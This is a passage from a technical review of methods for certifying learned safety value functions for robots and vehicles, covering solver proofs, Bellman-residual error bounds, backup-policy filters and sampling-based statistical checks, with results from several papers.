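The next table gives the share of the state space that the statistical check confirmed as safe, allowing a failure rate of 0.1%.

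| System | State variables | Residual only | Labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus a varying thrust setting | 0% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Racing car | 7 | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3% | 43.0% | 93.7% |

For the vertical drone, a grid solution gave a true safe share of 26.2%, so the combined method found nearly all of it. The combined method used labels from only 300 starting states. The version without the residual failed the check even with about 10 million labels.

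The number of state variables did not predict difficulty well. With 5,000 starting states for the labels, the combined method confirmed 89.8% of the quadrotor's state space as safe. For the racing car, it confirmed 0% with 150,000 starting states and about 76% with 300,000. A system with 40 state variables took about as long to train as the quadrotor, and the learned set recovered 97.1% of the true set. But in that system one variable influences the other 39, which do not influence one another, so the problem splits into small parts and an exact solution was available for comparison.

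Feng and colleagues also used the learned value to filter a racing policy that imitated an expert. Without the filter, the car crashed in all 30 runs, after 36 metres on average. With the filter, it did not crash in runs of 25 seconds and covered 187 metres on average. All runs started inside the confirmed safe set.

A simulator would be enough to produce the labels and check the results, even if nobody could write down its equations. Computing the residual requires those equations, but the residual gives a training signal at any state, including states near the boundary and states from which a real robot would crash.

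The results cover time horizons of only 1.0 to 1.2 seconds and do not include disturbances. Feng and colleagues list longer horizons and disturbances as open problems. The results also depend on an accurate model, which the fixed filter in the racing experiments with SAGE lacked.

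## Checking a learned value function

Feng and colleagues checked their learned sets by simulation before using them in a filter. Most methods for learning safety values come only with a convergence proof. The proof applies in the limit of infinitely many updates, so the network at the end of training may still give the wrong sign at some states. Test episodes can't rule out such errors either, because they visit only finitely many states.

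### Two conditions for a safe set

Let K be the set of states with V(s) ≤ 0, where V is the trained network. K is safe if two conditions hold at every state s in it:

1. Constraint satisfaction: h(s) ≤ 0.
2. Forward invariance: some action leads to a next state s' with V(s') ≤ 0.

Every state in K satisfies the constraints and has an action that keeps the system in K. By induction, a system that starts in K can stay safe forever, even though each condition concerns only a single step. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses these conditions with a fixed policy that chooses the action.

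V can pass both tests without being close to V_h*. For the car with 5 m/s² of braking, the function v²/8 − d overstates the stopping distance at every speed. The set it defines is still safe, because full braking always keeps the car inside it, and its only drawback is that it excludes some states from which the car could stop.

The exact solution of the discounted safety Bellman equation fails the second test. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 s, a car 4.68 m from the wall at 7 m/s has a discounted value of −0.03, so it belongs to K. After one step of full braking its value is +0.02, and any other action gives a higher value. The car has left K and will hit the wall. Checking forward invariance can therefore detect discounting errors as well as network errors.

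### What an error bound gives

Another kind of certificate bounds the network's error at every state, so that |V(s) − V_h*(s)| ≤ ε. The largest feasible set consists of the states with V_h*(s) ≤ 0, so it contains every state with V(s) ≤ −ε and no state with V(s) > ε. The bound does not determine whether the states with −ε < V(s) ≤ ε are feasible.

A bound on the average error gives neither set. A network that is exact at 99% of states and 2 m too low at the rest has an average error of only 0.02 m. But if those remaining states lie near the boundary, many of them may look safe with more than a metre to spare. A small training loss has the same weakness because it is also an average.

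Even a uniform bound ε on the network's error guarantees only that a safe action exists. If the controller picks the action whose next state has the lowest learned value, the true value of that state can exceed the lowest achievable value by up to 2ε, because the network may be ε too low for the chosen action and ε too high for the best one. These gaps can add up over many steps and take the system out of the feasible set.

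### From the equation's error to the value's error

When a system has no known solution to compare the network with, one can still check how well the network satisfies the equation that V_h* solves. *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj et al., 2026) turns such a check into a bound on the value error.

Let W be the true solution of a discounted Bellman equation, Ŵ the network, and B the Bellman update, so that BW = W. Suppose that one update changes Ŵ by at most δ at any state. This change is the Bellman residual. Writing D for the largest difference between Ŵ and W:

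1. D is at most the distance from Ŵ to BŴ plus the distance from BŴ to BW.
2. The distance from Ŵ to BŴ is at most δ by assumption.
3. The distance from BŴ to BW is at most γD, because the update is a contraction.
4. Hence D ≤ δ + γD, which gives D ≤ δ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, the error bound is again 100 times the residual, so guaranteeing the car's value to within 0.5 m would require a residual below 0.005 m at every state. With the discounted safety Bellman equation, the bound would also be on the error relative to the discounted solution, which is already 0.69 m too low at 10 m/s.

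Solanki and colleagues avoid this problem by certifying the travel-cost value from their earlier work, whose sign is exact at any discount rate. They also derive a bound from the continuous-time equation

λW = min over a of { c(s, a) + ∇W · f(s, a) }

where c is the travel cost, f gives the velocity of the state and λ is the discount rate per unit of time. Adding a constant k to W changes the left side by λk and leaves the right side alone. If the two sides differ by at most η for the network, shifting it up or down by η/λ makes the difference positive everywhere or negative everywhere. A comparison theorem then places the true solution between the two shifted functions, so the value error is at most η/λ, provided that the error on the boundary of the region is no larger.

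Solanki and colleagues check the bound on η with a satisfiability solver, a program that either finds numbers satisfying a formula or proves that there are none. They write the trained network as a formula, and the solver searches for a state where the two sides differ by more than η. If it finds one, they can add nearby states to the training data and try again. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) had already alternated training and solver checks in this way for value networks trained on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

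The test system was again the double integrator, with accelerations between −1 and 1 and λ = 1 per second. The solver dReal found no state with position and velocity between −2.5 and 2.5 where the two sides differed by more than 0.1, up to a numerical tolerance of 10⁻⁸. If the boundary condition also holds, the value error is at most 0.1, which is a fifth of the range of the true values (−0.5 to 0). On a grid, the network differed from a numerical solution by only about 0.01.

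The experiment reports no bound on the boundary error, so it does not establish that a function that nearly satisfies the equation is close to the true value function. The bound from the Bellman residual also assumes that the system stays in the box for one step under every control. A double integrator violates this assumption when it is at the right edge of the box and moving right, because it leaves the box at once.

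A more basic problem for safety is that the travel-cost value is never positive and is 0 wherever the system can't reach the target. A network within ε of W can never exceed ε, so the outer set Ŵ ≤ ε contains every state. The system can certainly reach the target from any state in the inner set Ŵ < −ε, which is useful if the target is a goal. If the cost is positive in a failure set that the controller must avoid, the same argument can prove that failure is unavoidable from a state, but it can hardly ever prove that a state is safe, because every safe state has a true value of 0 and an error of up to ε leaves room for a small positive value.

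Both bounds need the equations of motion, and training in this experiment also used them. The paper offers no guarantee that retraining on counterexamples will ever produce a network that passes.

### Searching for counterexamples on nine tasks

Yang and colleagues check the two conditions directly, so they need only the sign of V to be right. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Train V for a fixed policy with the discounted safety Bellman equation. They use γ = 0.9, which makes the set K much too large.
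2. Search for counterexamples by following gradients, 1,000 at a time, and retrain V on them. A counterexample is a state in K that violates the constraint or from which the policy leaves K. Most lie close to the boundary, so the search turns to run along it.
3. When the search finds hardly anything more, ask a solver for a proof that no counterexample exists. If it returns a counterexample, go back to retraining.

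The solver can give a proof because the networks are piecewise linear. Each hidden unit outputs either its input or 0, so fixing which units are active makes the network a linear function. The solver uses a yes-or-no variable for whether each unit is active and rules out large groups of combinations at once. A value network with two hidden layers of 32 units has up to 2⁶⁴ combinations. To reduce this number, Yang and colleagues train the network to use the same active units for nearby states.

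Retraining on counterexamples tends to shrink K, sometimes until it is empty, because an empty set passes both tests. One remedy is to find states outside K that violate no constraint and from which the policy enters K in one step, then train V to be negative there, which adds them to K. If K is safe, it stays safe when these states are added.

The researchers tested the method on Cersyve-9, their own benchmark of nine control tasks, using an eight-core desktop processor. The fine-tuning times include time spent on failed proof attempts. The last column gives the share of the fixed policy's feasible set that K covers.

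| Task | State variables | Fine-tuning | Final proof | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 29 s | 0.5 s | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 31 s | 4 s | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 175 s | 12 s | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 185 s | 1.4 s | 75% |
| Planar quadrotor | 4 | 55 s | 3 s | 91% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 83 s | 172 s | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | 322 s | 48 s | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 312 s | 87% |
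| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 6 s | 40% |

All nine networks passed. The robot arm needed 15 attempts at a proof. In each of the first 14, the solver found a counterexample after the gradient search had stopped finding any, so a long gradient search that finds no counterexample is weak evidence that none exists.

Yang and colleagues estimated the shares by simulating the policy for 100 steps from random states. Most of the policies were simple linear controllers, so the largest feasible set may be bigger than the simulations suggest, which would make the shares smaller. Six state variables is also about the limit for grid methods, so the benchmark shows that verification can be fast, but not that it works on systems too large for a grid.

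The proofs need a model of the dynamics. Yang and colleagues used the exact equations for linear systems, but for nonlinear ones they fitted a network to sampled transitions and proved safety for the fitted model. In the robot dog task, they fitted the network to the combined behaviour of the robot and its controller. They acknowledge the mismatch between this model and the real robot, and leave exact verification of nonlinear systems to future work.

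A margin could account for the model's prediction error. If the predicted next state is always within e of the true one, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance, then requiring V ≤ −Le at the predicted state guarantees V ≤ 0 at the true one. But e would have to bound the prediction error at every state in K, and a finite test set can't establish that without further assumptions.

A filter based on V must predict the next state while the system runs to decide whether an action is safe. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, remove this requirement by verifying a function Q(s, a) instead. They prove that whenever Q(s, a) ≤ 0, the current state s satisfies the constraint and the next state s' has some action a' with Q(s', a') ≤ 0. A filter can then evaluate Q for a proposed action without a model.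 The proof still uses the equations of motion, so only the running filter is model-free.

Li and colleagues tested Q-functions with three to six inputs on four systems: a one-dimensional double integrator, a two-dimensional double integrator, a unicycle and a robot arm. With an ordinary network, the verified set was empty on all four. They then processed the state and the action in separate branches and multiplied the results, because an action's effect on the value is roughly the product of the action and a quantity that depends on the state. The verified sets then had sizes from 0.47 to 0.69, presumably as shares of all state-action pairs.

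### Keeping a way back to a certified set

A controller can rely on a small set already proven safe and check at every step that the system can still return to it, instead of certifying a large learned set in advance. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) takes this approach. The small set is a region around a steady state, such as hovering, and a linear controller provably keeps the system inside it.

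A learned backup policy steers the system into the base set from farther away. Its training uses a safe-arrival value, which is higher for better outcomes, unlike V_h:

- In the base set, the value is 1.
- In the failure set, it is 0.
- Elsewhere, it is β times the value of the next state, with β between 0 and 1.

If the system arrives after N steps under the backup policy without a violation, the value is β^N. If it fails or never arrives, the value is 0. Maximising this value therefore favours safe arrival over failure, and early arrival over late. After arrival, the base controller keeps the system safe.

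The backup set contains all states from which the backup policy reaches the base set within a time T without a violation. When the task policy proposes an action, the method works as follows:

1. Simulate the backup policy from the current state for time T.
2. Calculate how a change in the present action would affect the safety margin at each point of that simulation and the final position relative to the base set.
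3. Turn these effects into linear limits on the action.
4. Execute the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

Inside the backup set, the backup policy's action satisfies the limits, so there is always a permitted action. The limits also apply while the task policy trains, and gradients pass through them, so the policy can learn to earn reward within them.

The word "provably" in the title refers to a theorem with these assumptions:

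- The dynamics are known and deterministic, and the rate of change of the state is linear in the control, apart from a term that depends only on the state.
- The base controller provably stays in the base set.
- Every starting state lies in the backup set.
- The limits hold exactly along the whole simulated return. The implementation checks a finite number of points, and smooth dynamics and a sufficiently fast control rate must cover the gaps.

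Under these assumptions, no task policy can violate the constraint, even if it is untrained. The proof also doesn't require the learned safe-arrival value to be accurate. A poor backup policy makes the backup set smaller and the system more cautious, but the system remains safe. The theorem does not cover disturbances, perception errors or an inaccurate model. Yun and colleagues argue that formal guarantees are generally impossible without prior knowledge of the dynamics.

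Yun and colleagues tested a drone with ten state variables that had to follow a vertical loop rising to 3.5 m under a 3 m ceiling. None of the 10,000 test episodes violated the limit. The typical position error was 0.59 m with the learned backup policy and 1.34 m with a hand-designed one. The learned policy could return from 84% of the states relevant to the task, and the hand-designed one from 60%. When they removed the limits after training, every episode became unsafe.

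Ordinary reinforcement learning with a high penalty for violations was safe in 99.9% of the drone episodes, although it had no safety proof. A near-perfect test score is therefore weak evidence that a method has a safety guarantee.

Training took 40 minutes for the backup policy and about 13 hours for the task policy on one graphics card. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. In a test with a three-state unicycle and a longer time T, the backup set covered 98% of the largest feasible set computed on a grid, measured in one cross-section. The drone had no grid solution to compare against.

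### Checking by sampling

A statistical check gives up certainty about every state and bounds the share of unsafe states instead. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw N random states from K, simulate the learned policy from each, and count the k runs that end in a violation. They then find a share p such that

sum over i from 0 to k of C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N−i) ≤ β

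where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if a share p of K is unsafe. If this probability is at most β, one can claim with confidence 1 − β that no more than a share p is unsafe.

This result comes from scenario optimisation, which derives guarantees for uncertain problems from random samples. Conformal prediction, which uses errors on a held-out sample to bound future errors, leads to the same formula. Conformal prediction describes the safe share of K with a beta distribution whose parameters are N − k and k + 1. Lin and Bansal prove more generally that the standard form of conformal prediction is a special case of scenario optimisation.

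If no run fails, the formula reduces to (1 − p)^N ≤ β. Claiming with 99% confidence that 99.9% of K is safe requires about 4,600 runs without a failure. Reducing β to 10⁻¹⁶ raises this to about 36,800. The number of runs therefore grows slowly as β shrinks, but each tenfold cut in p requires about ten times as many runs.

In such a claim, the 99.9% is a share of the states in K, weighted by how often the sampling draws them. The confidence level reflects the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. Neither is the probability that a particular run will be safe. If the dynamics are deterministic, for example, every run from an unsafe state fails.

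The claim also doesn't specify where the unsafe states are. Suppose 0.1% of K is unsafe, and all the unsafe states lie in a boundary strip that makes up 2% of K. Then 5% of the strip is unsafe. If a safety filter lets the task policy approach the boundary, the system may spend much of its time in that strip.

Lin and Bansal tested the method on three cars that must avoid one another, a system with nine state variables. Of 3,684,118 runs, 731 failed, which gives 90% confidence that the probability of safety is at least 99.979%. Raising the confidence to 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ (β = 10⁻¹⁶) lowers that bound only to about 99.97%. An earlier version of the method required every run in the set to succeed and certified a volume of 0.56 at a safety probability of 99.999%. Allowing some failures increased the volume to 0.81 and lowered the probability to 99.974%.

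They also retrained the value network on the simulated outcomes, giving much more weight to errors that made a state look too safe. With p at most 0.01%, this enlarged the cars' safe set by 2.3%. In a rocket-landing task with six state variables and forbidden zones, the original network had no safe set that met this limit on p, while the retrained network had one with a volume of 0.19.

The check covers only a finite time horizon, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Adding random disturbances to the simulator would support a claim about that kind of noise, but not about the worst case.

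Sampling works for any value function and policy, and it doesn't require the system's equations if a simulator can start the system in any chosen state. Sampling on a physical robot would take thousands of starts, many of them close to danger, and the robot would actually undergo every failure counted. A log can't replace these runs, because its trajectories follow the behaviour policy rather than the policy being checked. A designer who has only a log can fit a model to it and run the check on that model, but the resulting percentage applies to the model rather than the real system.
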